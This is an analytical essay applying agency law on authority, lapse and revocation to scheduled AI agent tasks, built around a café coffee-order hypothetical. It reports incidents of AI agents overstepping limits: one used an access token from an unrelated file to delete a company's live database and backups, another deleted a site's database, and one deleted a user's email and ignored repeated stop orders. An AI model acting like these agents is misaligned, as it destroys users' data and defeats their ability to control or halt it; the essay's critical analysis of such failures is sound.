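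Riedl and Desai describe a principal who wants a document sent by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., the agent might reasonably pay $95 for a private carrier instead of $75 for the post office, given recent problems with the mail. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and may have to pay the extra $50 personally. The limit allows the $95 choice, but the choice is reasonable because the more expensive service helps the document arrive by 10 a.m., as the principal asked. An agent who spent $95 on a carrier no faster or more reliable than the cheaper one would find that choice harder to justify.

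Accepting terms and conditions is a more awkward unlisted step, because an AI agent that shops online will meet them constantly. The American Law Institute (2018) reported on *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, in which homeowners hired roofers who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the homeowners to those terms, including a requirement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. It cited the Restatement's comment that someone who wants a thing done can be assumed to want the agent to take the necessary steps and to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". On that reasoning, a roofer who is authorised to buy shingles is also authorised to open the packages.

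A Nebraska case about a nursing home had the opposite outcome. According to Open Casebook's extract from *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, Manda Baker, born in 1912, read and spoke little English. Since 1998, her son Frank had signed medical papers for her after discussing them with her. In November 2005 she entered a nursing home in Omaha. She stayed in her room while Frank went to the office and signed everything he was given without reading it. One paper was an agreement to arbitrate any dispute, and its heading stated that signing was not a condition of admission.

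After Manda's death Frank sued the home for negligence. The trial court held that he had actual authority to sign the arbitration agreement, because she had let him sign medical papers for years. The state's supreme court reversed. It accepted that she had authorised him to sign the papers required for her admission, but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional and gave up her right to go to court. The home's apparent authority argument also failed, because its employee couldn't reasonably have thought that Manda's permission covered the agreement.

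Both cases involved arbitration clauses, so the importance of the right can't by itself explain the difference. The roofers could hardly install the shingles without opening them, but Frank's mother would still have had her room if he had left one sheet unsigned. For the café, this suggests that a run has something like implied authority to accept the supplier's ordinary terms of sale if it can't buy coffee without accepting them. It wouldn't have authority to tick an optional box for a twelve-month subscription, even if the box appeared on the same page and the first month cost less than $900.

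A principal can enlarge an agent's authority by conduct. If the café's buyer buys at $21 a kilo in March and again in April, and the owner sees each invoice and pays it without comment, the buyer can reasonably infer that $21 is acceptable. In *Koricic*, however, Manda's years of consent covered medical documents that Frank had discussed with her, and did not give him a general power to sign. Similarly, two months of paying $21 may support another order at that price, but that is weak evidence of authority to pay $30 or to use a different supplier.

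Silence is good evidence of consent only if the owner knows about the purchase. A human buyer who puts the invoice on her desk has some reason to think she has seen it. A recurring task may leave its record in a run history she never opens, and she may not notice the payment among others from her account. A new session may also have no access to earlier runs, so it may not take into account that she accepted the March price or complained about it in April. She may therefore have to write into the prompt what a human buyer would have learned from her reactions.

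### Permission and ability

A person can be able to do something without having permission to do it. Open Casebook describes a hypothetical mechanic, hired to repair bikes, who steals the "store manager" badge while the owner is at lunch and starts selling bikes at a discount. The badge makes the sales possible, but the owner never gave the mechanic reason to think she wanted them. For software, the equivalent of the badge is usually a password or an access token, and the system that receives it may check nothing else.

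In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. After hitting a mismatch in the login credentials, it found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored there. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports, based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, that the token was in a file unrelated to the task.

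Abdelwahab confirms the main point in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: "The request was authenticated". Railway's system honoured it like any other. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest level Railway offers. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway has since recovered the data and now delays deletions made this way for 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard.

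The two companies disagreed about who had given the agent its access. A Railway spokeswoman called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that "was granted a fully permission API token", according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Crane told critics online that he "didn't give it access, it found it". This dispute matters a great deal for deciding whose security was worse, but less for deciding authority. An agent cannot learn what the principal wants from a token left in an unrelated file. Even if Crane had handed over the token himself, a human engineer would still have had to ask what it was for.

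On these facts, a human engineer would have had a poor argument for implied authority. Abdelwahab thinks the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing the credential problem, which is close to arguing that the act was incidental to the job. But deleting the volume wasn't a necessary or ordinary way to fix a login error, and nobody had checked what the volume held. The deletion also looked impossible to undo, which is a strong reason for a reasonable person to stop and ask.

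In its reply to Crane after the deletion, as Chandler quotes it, the agent cited a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent didn't use it for the deletion, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. But the rule's purpose was plain, so a human engineer couldn't have relied on the literal reading, just as the menagerie's buyer couldn't rely on donkeys not being horses. The agent also treated the deletion as a violation in its reply, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

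Chandler reports that in March a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site run by Alexey Grigorev. Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems, and it was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. He had arguably permitted some deletion, so the dispute here would be about how far the permission went. He later wrote that he had treated even the command to destroy as something he could delegate. His remedies were more backups, daily tests that they could be restored, and protection against deletion, which either limit the damage from an unauthorised act or make one harder to carry out.

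It is hard to tell how common such acts are. Chandler cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The count shows that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but it combines deception with ordinary overreach and does not include the total number of tasks.

PocketOS's agent was working from a current instruction. The distinction matters more for recurring tasks, because they can keep their access after the reasons for it have gone. An owner who sets up the coffee order with Anthropic's default settings gives each run access to every service she has connected, which may include her email and accounts. Tightening the network settings doesn't remove this access, because traffic to those services goes through Anthropic's servers. A run that answers the supplier's email about a delivery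 slot is taking an ordinary step in buying coffee. If it used the same email account to agree a two-year supply contract, nothing in the January instruction would justify that, even though the run had the technical means to do it. If the second model reviewing the run's actions let the message through, that wouldn't justify it either, because that model isn't the owner and can't expand what she asked for.

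### The blend at $22

One Monday in spring, the supplier's website lists the café's usual coffee as unavailable and offers a blend instead at $22 a kilo. Forty kilos cost $880, which is $80 more than the owner expected in January and $20 below her cap. The instruction specifies a quantity, a supplier, a price and a cap, but not a variety of coffee. On a literal reading, an order for the blend departs from the instruction only on price, and the cap seems to allow for that.

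A human buyer should first separate the price from the substitution. If the usual coffee had gone up to $22, the buyer would probably have authority to order it. The owner expected to pay $800 and set the limit at $900, so she must have been willing to spend somewhat more. She may have been thinking of extra kilos, but she didn't write that. A buyer who took the cap to cover a 10 per cent price rise would have a good argument under *Ireland v Livingston*, and the owner would bear the risk of the unclear cap.

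The substitution is harder to judge. The owner chose this supplier and kept reordering the same coffee, which suggests that she cares which one she gets. The cap limits spending and doesn't show whether she would accept a blend. A buyer who can reach her by phone should call, and one who orders without trying probably lacks authority, because it isn't reasonable to guess when asking would take two minutes. I expect courts would differ on this, though, since the word "coffee" does cover a blend.

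Other facts the buyer knows could change the answer either way. If the café's menu advertises coffee from a single farm, the buyer knows that a blend won't do, even if the order is under the cap. If the owner knowingly accepted and paid for the same blend in February, the buyer can probably order it again. If the owner is on a long flight and the café will run out of coffee on Tuesday, buying some of the blend may be a reasonable way to keep the café open. Even then, an order of 10 kg might be easier to defend than one of 40 kg.

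The law is likely to be less favourable to the owner when an AI run places the order. Because the run is her tool, she probably owes the $880 whether or not a human buyer would have had authority. Comparing the run with a human buyer still helps show whether it did what she asked. The run has only the January text and the supplier's page, which is about as much information as a temporary worker has on their first morning. Under the doctrine, that worker would be expected to notice that both the product and the price had changed, and to ask someone. A run that stops and sends the owner a question meets the same standard, but one that buys just because the total is under $900 mistakes her spending limit for a description of what she wanted.

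The current product may not let the AI ask in time, and the January instruction doesn't cover what to do if the usual coffee is missing. The AI then has to choose between an unwanted blend and an empty shelf, and the owner has never indicated which she would mind more. Agency law can't supply that preference, but the owner could have done so in a sentence, for example by writing that the cap is for price rises on the same coffee and that the AI should order nothing else without asking.

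A human buyer who guesses wrong will usually learn of the mistake when the bags arrive, but the run may make the same guess the following Monday. At $80 a week, the difference comes to $4,160 over a year. Each delivery that the owner knowingly accepts without complaint also makes it harder for her to claim that she never wanted the blend.

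## When does authority lapse without anyone revoking it?

In June the café closes for eight weeks of building work. The owner has told her staff, and her builder has confirmed the dates by email, but she hasn't edited the recurring task. If nobody acts, it will send eight more orders, worth $6,400.

A human buyer who knew about the closure would have no authority to place most of those orders, even though the owner never told the buyer to stop. Authority lapses when time, an event or a change in circumstances ends it without the principal withdrawing it.

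Courts presume that authority continues. US Legal Forms' *Duration and Termination of Agency* quotes a Kansas decision that presumes an existing agency has continued unless there is evidence that it ended or a great deal of time has passed. Anyone who claims that it ended has to prove it. DeMott writes in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that a principal's consent "continues to lurk" and can bind the principal to a later transaction they would by then prefer to avoid.

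### The grounds, and who must know

Sections 3.06 to 3.09 of the Restatement list the ways actual authority can end. The table covers the ones on the principal's side that don't involve revocation.

| Event | When the agent's authority ends | Must the agent have notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed term runs out | On the agreed date or event | The section sets no such condition |
| Circumstances change | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent | The test itself depends on what the agent could conclude |
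| An individual principal dies | When the agent has notice of the death | Yes |
| An individual principal loses capacity | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that there has been a formal ruling | Yes |
| An organisation closes down or begins to | At that point, unless other law provides otherwise | The section sets no such condition |

The American Law Institute also leaves room for statutes to add other grounds, which matters for some payment and trading instructions.

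An agreed term is the simplest case, because the agent knows the limit from the start. The limit can be an event. *Termination Of Agency*, a chapter in an old textbook, gives the example of a power of attorney (a document authorising someone to act for the signer) that lasts while the principal is out of the state. The agent's authority ends when the principal returns, without any further action by the principal.

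Authority also ends when the agent has finished the job. An agent whose only task is to sell a house has no authority after the sale. Buying coffee for one week doesn't finish the café's task, but some recurring tasks have a natural end. If a user asks for a daily search for a cheap flight to Lisbon and then buys a ticket elsewhere, the search has no purpose left, though the software may not detect that. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this "ghost execution". The login credentials still work, so the system lets the action through, and no part of it tracks whether the purpose still exists.

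### A reasonable time

The café's instruction has no end date. Under section 105 of the earlier, second Restatement, such authority ends after a reasonable time. Judge Kosicki (1969) applied that rule to a Connecticut family dispute in *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n*. In January 1966 Hubert Pons, who was 84 and in hospital, gave his niece Dorothy power of attorney. She kept the document at home, and in November she took a copy to two banks and asked for about $12,600 from his accounts. Neither bank paid, and Pons died fifteen days later.

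Pons's executor sued the banks and lost, mainly because Pons had been too confused in January to appoint anyone. But the court also accepted the banks' alternative defence that, even if the document had been valid, nine months was an unreasonable delay and Dorothy's authority had ended by implication.

How long authority can reasonably last depends on the kind of act, how formal the authorisation was and how likely the principal's purposes were to change. Authority to place a weekly coffee order for a working café could reasonably go on for years. The season can also set the limit. In *Cocquyt v. Shower*, an agent hoped to interest Denver investors in a purchase, and the court held that the parties couldn't have contemplated an agency that continued after the 1917 crops were planted.

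The third Restatement doesn't list the passing of a reasonable time as a separate ground for ending authority. Under its wording, a long delay would be one of the circumstances from which the agent should conclude that the principal no longer consents. Dorothy's authority had also gone unused, whereas the café's task runs every Monday. But that regular use is weak evidence of continuing consent if the owner hasn't looked at the task since January.

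### Death

English courts once held that a principal's death ended the agent's power even if neither the agent nor the third party knew of it. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* cites *Blades v. Free* (1829) for this rule. The rule fits DeMott's description of an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute, since a dead principal leaves nobody to extend. But it also meant that an agent could lose all authority with no means of finding out.

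The Illinois Appellate Court's *Bulkley v. Northern Trust Co* (1918) concerned something close to a recurring task. A customer had left brokers a standing order to sell some shares at a stated price, effective until executed. After the customer died, the brokers claimed commission on a sale and the estate refused to pay. The brokers lost because the death had revoked the order.

The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Law of Agency* (1975) considers an agent who sells shares at the price the principal set, not knowing that the principal has died. If the price keeps rising, the agent might, on general principles, owe the estate the increase in value, although the Commission knew of no case that directly supported this.

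Some American courts softened the rule. In *Ish v. Crane*, an Ohio court held a dead man's heirs to a deal made in good faith by people who hadn't heard of his death. The court reasoned partly that the agent had not needed to make the deal in the dead man's name. Legislatures went further. The Field Code, proposed for New York in 1865, would have ended authority on death only for people who had notice of it. New York never adopted the code, but California, Montana and the Dakotas enacted similar provisions. In England, the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects agents who act under a power of attorney without knowing that it has ended, and third parties who deal with them without knowing it either.

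The Commission gives several reasons for putting the loss on the principal's side. The principal chose to use an agent and expected to benefit. The third party rarely gains from the agent's involvement and can't avoid the risk by dealing with the principal in person. Commerce also depends on people being able to rely on deals they have no reason to doubt.

These reasons apply equally to a supplier who receives automated orders. The notice rule also protects an innocent agent from personal liability, which software does not need.

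Treating an automated order as the user's own act is also a problem when the user dies, because a dead person can't place an order. The supplier might therefore have a stronger claim against the estate if a human buyer who didn't know about the death had placed the order. It isn't clear how a court would handle an automated order in this situation.

### Loss of capacity

Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* tries to clarify the law on mental incapacity, which two English cases had left confused. In *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. He became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes. When he recovered, the tradesman sued him and won, but the three judges disagreed on whether the wife's authority had ended. In *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a lawsuit without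 knowing that their client had become insane before it began. The Court of Appeal held that the client's insanity had already ended their authority.

Higgins suggests looking at what the principal could still have done in person. A person of unsound mind could make a binding contract with a shopkeeper who didn't know of their condition, but couldn't conduct a lawsuit without a guardian.

Under the Restatement's simpler rule, authority continues until the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that there has been a formal ruling on it. This high bar is probably sensible, because people may be confused for a week after an operation and still need someone to pay their bills. A buyer who hears that the café owner is in hospital and delirious keeps their authority, but may still have to stop buying if the circumstances make it clear that she wouldn't want the coffee.

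Even permanent incapacity needn't end an agent's authority if the principal has planned for it. Under section 3.08(2), a written instrument can make authority continue after the principal loses capacity, or take effect only then, but this exception doesn't cover the principal's death. An instrument that makes authority continue is usually called a durable power of attorney, and families use one so that a relative can manage someone's affairs after a stroke or during dementia.

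A saved prompt is a poor substitute for a durable power of attorney. Even if the café owner typed "keep ordering if I become incapacitated", software can't hold authority in its own right, and nobody would be in a position to decide whether the café still needed coffee. She would do better to appoint a person under a durable power and make sure that person can find and stop her recurring tasks.

Bucci and colleagues propose that software respond to incapacity directly by tracking a "subject agency state", which runs from normal to permanently incapacitated and depends on signals such as whether the user is present and responding. If the user becomes unresponsive, authority would pass to someone the user had chosen in advance. This would happen much earlier than under the Restatement, and silence is weak evidence of incapacity. The draft also leaves open who would have the authority to decide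 what state a user is in. It would be easier to defend using the same signals as a reason to pause a purchase and ask.

### What the agent should have concluded

For most stale instructions, the question will be whether changed circumstances have ended the agent's authority. US Legal Forms mentions changes in the value of goods or in business conditions, and changes in the law that make the act illegal. An agent told to buy silver should at least check with the principal if the price doubles overnight. The agent is held to what a reasonable person with the same information would have concluded, even if the agent failed to draw that conclusion.

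A scheduler only starts the run, so it can't conclude that authority has lapsed. An AI model can weigh evidence of a lapse, but only evidence that reaches it during the run, so a lot depends on the task's design.

Suppose the run receives only the January prompt and the supplier's web page. Neither mentions the closure, so a human buyer with the same information could reasonably place all eight orders. This result is awkward because the less information a task can access, the longer its authority seems to last. The law guards against human agents who avoid finding things out. The Commission recommended that an agent's knowledge should include knowing of circumstances that "would put a reasonable man on his inquiry". That helps when an agent has ignored something suspicious, but not when a run has seen nothing suspicious.

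Now suppose the run can read the owner's email and calendar, and the builder's message is there. One can reasonably argue that access should count as notice here, even though it wouldn't for a human buyer who had the inbox password, because the software could find the message in seconds, while a human might need an afternoon to go through the messages.

But an inbox may hold thousands of messages, almost any of which could bear on some task, and the owner may have connected it for another purpose. She also received the builder's email herself, so her complaint would be that the software failed to tell her something she already knew. If access always counted as notice, a provider worried about blame would also have a reason to let runs read less.

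Under a better rule, access alone wouldn't count as notice, but a run with easy access should need less suspicion before it looks further. If the run opens the inbox to find the supplier's confirmation and sees a message headed "Closure dates", it should read that message before it orders, as a human buyer would have to.

The owner can avoid most of this argument by telling the run what to check. She could instruct it in the prompt to check the calendar and the builder's emails each Monday, and to order only if the café will be open when the coffee arrives. If the run then misses the email, it has failed to follow the instruction. But she has to think of the conditions in advance, and a check for closures won't reveal that she has decided to sell tea instead.

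She also needs to decide what happens if the check fails, perhaps because the calendar has disconnected. Bucci and colleagues think a system that can't confirm its authority should normally refuse to act, except where stopping would do more harm. In a busy week, running out of coffee might be worse than an extra delivery. The run should also ask her if a message says the café has closed, since anyone can send such an email.

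### Tasks whose creator has gone

A task can outlast its creator's involvement. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for a reminder every Tuesday to check a link between two software systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the link, but the task still runs, posting to an archived Slack channel and charging a budget that nobody reviews. According to the post, such tasks accumulate because the agent's task is tied only to a user who may not remember asking for it, whereas a manager or teammate usually inherits a job run by ordinary company software.

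If an employee set up the task for a firm, the firm is the principal and the employee was its agent. Her authority ends when she leaves, but the firm may still want what the task does. The rules for subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the agent's work, offer a rough parallel. According to US Legal Forms, a subagent's authority ends when the appointing agent dies, unless the agent made the appointment at the principal's request. By analogy, the case for continued authority is stronger for a purchasing task that the firm asked a manager to create than for one she started on her own initiative. The account the task uses may still work only because nobody has closed it, so a working account doesn't settle whether the task is still authorized.

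A change of role is harder to assess. If the café's manager moves to a sister restaurant, a human assistant would ask the new manager whether to keep buying the same coffee. A run may have no information about the change. Even if it is designed to stop and ask, its question may go to the old manager, who no longer handles the café's orders, or to an inbox nobody reads.

Whether an owner's death ends a buyer's authority can depend on how the owner held the business. If the owner held the café personally, a human buyer's authority ends once the buyer has notice of the death. If a company owns the café, the company remains the principal, so the death doesn't by itself end the buyer's authority. The software would behave the same in both cases and might keep ordering until a payment failed.

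### Eight weeks in June

A human buyer who had read the builder's email would stop ordering when the café closed. According to US Legal Forms, changed conditions can suspend authority as well as end it, so the buyer wouldn't need a new instruction to start again. On the last Monday of the closure, a good buyer would probably place an order so that the café had coffee when it reopened. The owner would have spent $800 during the eight weeks instead of $6,400.

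A run given only the January prompt would buy all 320 kg, and the owner would probably owe the supplier for all of it because the software is her tool.

A run that could read her email, but had no instruction to look there, might not find the message. Later runs would have more reason to look. Suppose the supplier emails after the first delivery to say that the driver found the door locked. A buyer who saw that message would have to contact the owner before ordering again. But if each run starts in a new session, the next one won't learn about the locked door unless it checks the inbox.

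A run that checks for closures before ordering would avoid most of the waste if the owner worded the condition carefully. If she wrote "order only if the café is open today", the run would also skip the order on the last Monday of the closure, and she would reopen without coffee.

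## How does a user revoke a task's authority, and when does that take effect?

The owner of a closed café remembers that her coffee task is still running when a second delivery arrives. She types "stop the coffee orders" in an ordinary chat with the AI system and goes back to dealing with the builders. The chat isn't connected to the scheduler that starts the runs, so six more orders go out, worth $4,800.

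If she had sent those words to a human buyer, they would have been a revocation, which is a principal's withdrawal of authority by a manifestation to the agent. The buyer would have had no actual authority to place further orders after reading them.

### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

Section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lets a principal revoke an agent's actual authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. An agent can resign in the same way. A revocation or resignation takes effect when the other party has notice, meaning they know of it, have reason to know of it or have received an effective notification.

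A principal can therefore have the power to revoke without having the right to. Suppose the café owner hires a buyer and promises in writing to keep them until December. If she dismisses them in March, she breaks her promise and may owe them damages for lost pay. But the buyer's authority to order coffee in her name still ends in March. Similarly, someone who has prepaid for a year of an AI service can stop a task early even if they can't get a refund.

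DeMott defends this rule with the same idea she applies to reading instructions. An agent serves the principal's present wishes over past ones, including a past wish to be bound. She uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade with age, he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Years later, his wife may have to choose between the young man's wishes and the older man's. If he had instead told an agent to hand over the land when he inherited it, the agent wouldn't face that choice, because the older man could cancel the instruction.

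DeMott's business example resembles a hotel management contract, in which an owner hires a company to run the hotel for years and promises to leave the company in charge. The company may have recruited staff and turned down other work, so it has a good claim to compensation if the owner removes it early. But if the owner couldn't remove it at all, the company would be signing contracts in the owner's name against the owner's wishes, while supposedly acting on the owner's behalf.

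People sometimes have good reasons to bind their later selves. The café owner might know that she panics in slow weeks and cancels orders she later needs. Agency is a poor way to deal with that, because she could still revoke the task's authority even if her January prompt said "keep ordering even if I tell you to stop." Someone who wants to give up the power to change a decision needs a different legal device, such as a completed gift or an irrevocable trust.

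### Powers given as security

A principal usually can't revoke a power given as security. Under section 3.12, this is a power that protects someone's title to property or secures the performance of a duty, and that exists for the benefit of its holder or a third person. Suppose the café owner borrows $20,000 for an espresso machine and gives the lender the power to sell the machine if she stops repaying. If she could cancel that power when she missed a payment, it wouldn't protect the lender.

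Unless the parties agree otherwise, the lender's power also survives the owner's loss of capacity, and it survives her death if the debt does. Under section 3.13, the power ends when she repays the loan, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. The Restatement treats some proxies to vote shares in much the same way.

The coffee task clearly falls outside this exception. The supplier wants the orders to continue and the provider wants its subscription fee, but neither holds the task as security for something the owner owes.

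A lender's own task could come closer to meeting the conditions in section 3.12. Suppose the loan agreement lets the lender collect 5 per cent of the café's card takings each day until the owner has repaid, and the lender uses an AI agent to calculate and collect the amount. If this arrangement met the conditions, the power would belong to the lender, and the AI agent would be the lender's tool. The owner couldn't end the power by telling the software to stop, and cutting off its access might breach the loan agreement, though she might have a separate right to stop payments through her bank. The power would end once she had repaid the $20,000. If nobody updated the balance and the task collected another day's share, the lender would have no right to the money.

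### What each off-switch stops

Most recurring tasks are done only for the user, so the user can end them at any time. Finding a control that works is harder. The options below act on different parts of the system.

| What the user does | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a chat to stop | The task, if the chat can reach the scheduler | Every later run, if it can't |
| Edits the prompt | Use of the old wording in later runs | The schedule, and probably any run that began with the old wording |
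| Pauses the schedule | Later scheduled runs | Nothing new, but the saved task can resume |
| Deletes the task | Later runs of that task | At OpenAI, copies that other people made from a shared link |
| Withdraws an access token | At Anthropic, new runs that rely on that token | Runs that a clock or a GitHub event starts |
| Disconnects an account | New work that needs the account | The schedule, and requests that an outside service has already accepted |
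| Uses an administrator's switch | At Anthropic, existing cloud tasks for every member of the organisation | Requests that an outside service has already accepted |

Asking in a chat to stop a task is the least predictable of these methods, because the result depends on which chat the user is in. In a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user can list or cancel that session's tasks in plain language. Google lets a user change a schedule by asking in that task's thread or by using a separate Schedules page. Anthropic's product for general office work has a Scheduled page with controls to pause, edit and delete tasks. But Anthropic has merged that product with ordinary chat, and both now start from the same message box. Because that box accepts new tasks, a user could easily assume it can also cancel existing ones.

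At OpenAI, deleting a task's chat only pauses the task, while at Google, deleting a task thread deletes all of its schedules. Deleting an OpenAI task leaves its chat in place.

Some controls that seem to stop a task permanently only pause it. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that turning the agent off pauses all its schedules and that turning it back on resumes them automatically. A café owner who turned the agent off in June and back on in September to plan a holiday could accidentally restart her coffee orders. A human buyer whose authority she had revoked in June would need a new instruction to start ordering again, and a request for help with a holiday wouldn't restore that authority.

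Anthropic's cloud tasks likewise resume on their own if the user restores a lost GitHub connection within the 72-hour limit. In Claude Code, closing a session stops its tasks from firing, but resuming it restores most of the tasks that haven't expired. Pressing Escape in Claude Code stops one kind of loop but not other scheduled tasks.

### Runs that have already started

Stopping a task's future runs and stopping the one in progress are often separate steps. When a user cancels or downgrades a subscription, for example, Google pauses the schedules but lets tasks in progress finish. If Gemini is using Chrome on the user's computer, clicking Stop in the browser's side panel ends only the browsing, and Gemini may carry on through a browser on Google's servers or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the separate Stop button in the box where they type to Gemini. Closing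 the laptop may not stop the task either, since Gemini might switch to the remote browser to finish it.

At Anthropic, each run opens as a session that the user can archive. The run history then marks the run as "Cancelled" unless it failed, even if it had already succeeded. An owner who sees "Cancelled" beside Monday's run therefore can't assume that her coffee order didn't go through.

The provider may be unable to stop some actions that a run has already started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking an agent's login credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The user has to deal with the service that is carrying it out. Revoking the credential can stop the agent from trying again, but it doesn't show whether the first attempt went through.

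Agency law similarly distinguishes acts before revocation from acts after it. If a human buyer orders coffee at 9:00 and learns at 9:05 that the owner has revoked their authority, the order was authorised when the buyer placed it. The owner can ask the supplier to cancel, but the supplier doesn't have to agree just because she has changed her mind.

Delegation makes a run harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service. The person in charge then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local program exit. The task appears to have stopped, but a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. In the café's case, a run sends a separate purchasing program a request to hold 40 kg of coffee and confirm the order that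 evening. The owner cancels the run at noon, but the purchasing program still confirms the order at six.

Cancelling a task in these systems is often only a request to stop. Zhu and Wang point out that this is true of two common protocols, MCP (which connects AI models to outside tools) and A2A (which lets AI agents work with each other), so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Their main remedy is for the system to stop issuing permission under the old authorisation, and for each service that could still act on that authorisation to block it. In their tests, which used no real outside services, an action the agent had already scheduled still took effect when they only cancelled the task, and also when they cut off permission without blocking the old authorisation at the services. When they also blocked it there, the services rejected the action.

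Shutting down everything the task touched can stop too much. For example, the purchasing program might also be ordering the café's milk under a separate instruction. Zhu and Wang would let it keep ordering milk, but only on the authority of that instruction. They would also have the system report "indeterminate" when it can't tell whether the old work has stopped, instead of treating a lack of response as success. Their method needs cooperation from every service involved, and a small coffee supplier's website is unlikely to offer it.

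*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. It recommends passing the stop signal down to the sub-agents and checking at every sensitive step that the request still has its principal's approval, particularly after a delay or a handover.

Human subagents also need notice of a revocation. Under section 3.15, a subagent has an agency relationship with both the principal and the agent who appointed them. Because revocation takes effect on notice, a subagent who has not received it may still have actual authority after the main agent has lost it. A buyer who learns that the owner has cancelled the coffee should therefore tell the assistant who is about to order it.

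### The OpenClaw inbox

A stop message can fail even when the user sends it to the agent doing the work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to tidy her email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to look through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway.

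Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the agent by instant message to stop. Tom's Hardware counts two such orders, worded differently, and neither worked. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended its processes by hand.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her original instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so the model can keep working. Compaction would explain why the agent didn't ask first, but not by itself why it didn't stop when later ordered to. The reports rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that this happened once, to someone who knows the technology well, but they don't show how often it happens.

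A human assistant in the same position would never have had authority to delete anything, because Yue had asked only for suggestions. Forgetting the condition wouldn't have given the assistant that authority, since a belief that rests on forgetting a clear instruction is hardly reasonable. Any authority the assistant had to work on the inbox would also have ended as soon as they read the first "stop".

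Software can receive a message that would count as notice to a person and still carry on. Yue's messages could work only if the agent acted on them, but ending the processes didn't depend on the agent. A control like that is much more reliable for stopping a run, though it wouldn't restore an email the agent had permanently deleted.

### Which part of the system has to know?

The café owner's message failed for a simpler reason: it never reached the part of the system that had to act on it. A human buyer receives instructions, remembers when to order, places the order and keeps the password. An AI system may split these jobs among a chat, a scheduler, a run and a connector. None of them is a person, so none can have notice in the legal sense. But courts have long dealt with firms in which one employee hears something and another acts without knowing it.

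Under the Restatement, telling someone at a firm counts as telling the firm if that person has actual or apparent authority to receive the message. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that American states have widely adopted, allows a little more time. Under section 1-202, notice to an organisation takes effect for a particular transaction when it reaches the person handling it, or when it would have reached them had the organisation taken reasonable care to pass it on. Under both rules, a firm can't avoid notice by keeping information from passing between its departments.

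A client who leaves a message with a firm's front desk has told the firm, but one who mentions it to the night cleaner probably hasn't. If the same approach applied to an AI system, much would depend on which of the two the chat resembles. It looks more like the front desk, because the provider built it to take instructions, gave it the same name as the scheduled product and may even have put both behind one message box. The provider is also the only party that can connect the chat to the scheduled product.

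A provider has reasons to keep chats separate from task controls. A user who types "stop the coffee orders" might only want help translating the line for a sign. If any chat could delete any task, a misunderstanding could cancel a payroll run. The provider can also fairly point out that it offers a page with a clearly marked pause control.

These are good reasons not to let the chat cancel the task by itself, but they don't justify letting the owner believe it has. A receptionist who can't cancel an order can still pass on the message or give the caller the right number. Similarly, a chat that can't reach the scheduler could tell the owner that the orders will continue until she pauses them on another page.

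### Six more orders

Suppose the owner had used a buying firm with two offices, one that takes clients' calls and another that places the orders. On the Tuesday after the second order, she calls the first office and tells it to stop the coffee orders. The next order isn't due until Monday. Any reasonable office routine would pass her message to the second office within six days, so under either rule the firm would have no actual authority to place the remaining six orders.

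The results could differ under the two rules if she rang at 8:59 on Monday and the other office ordered at 9:00. Under the Restatement, her notification to the firm would take effect when the first office took the call. Under the Code's approach, that one order might still be authorised, because even a careful firm needs more than a minute to pass on a message.

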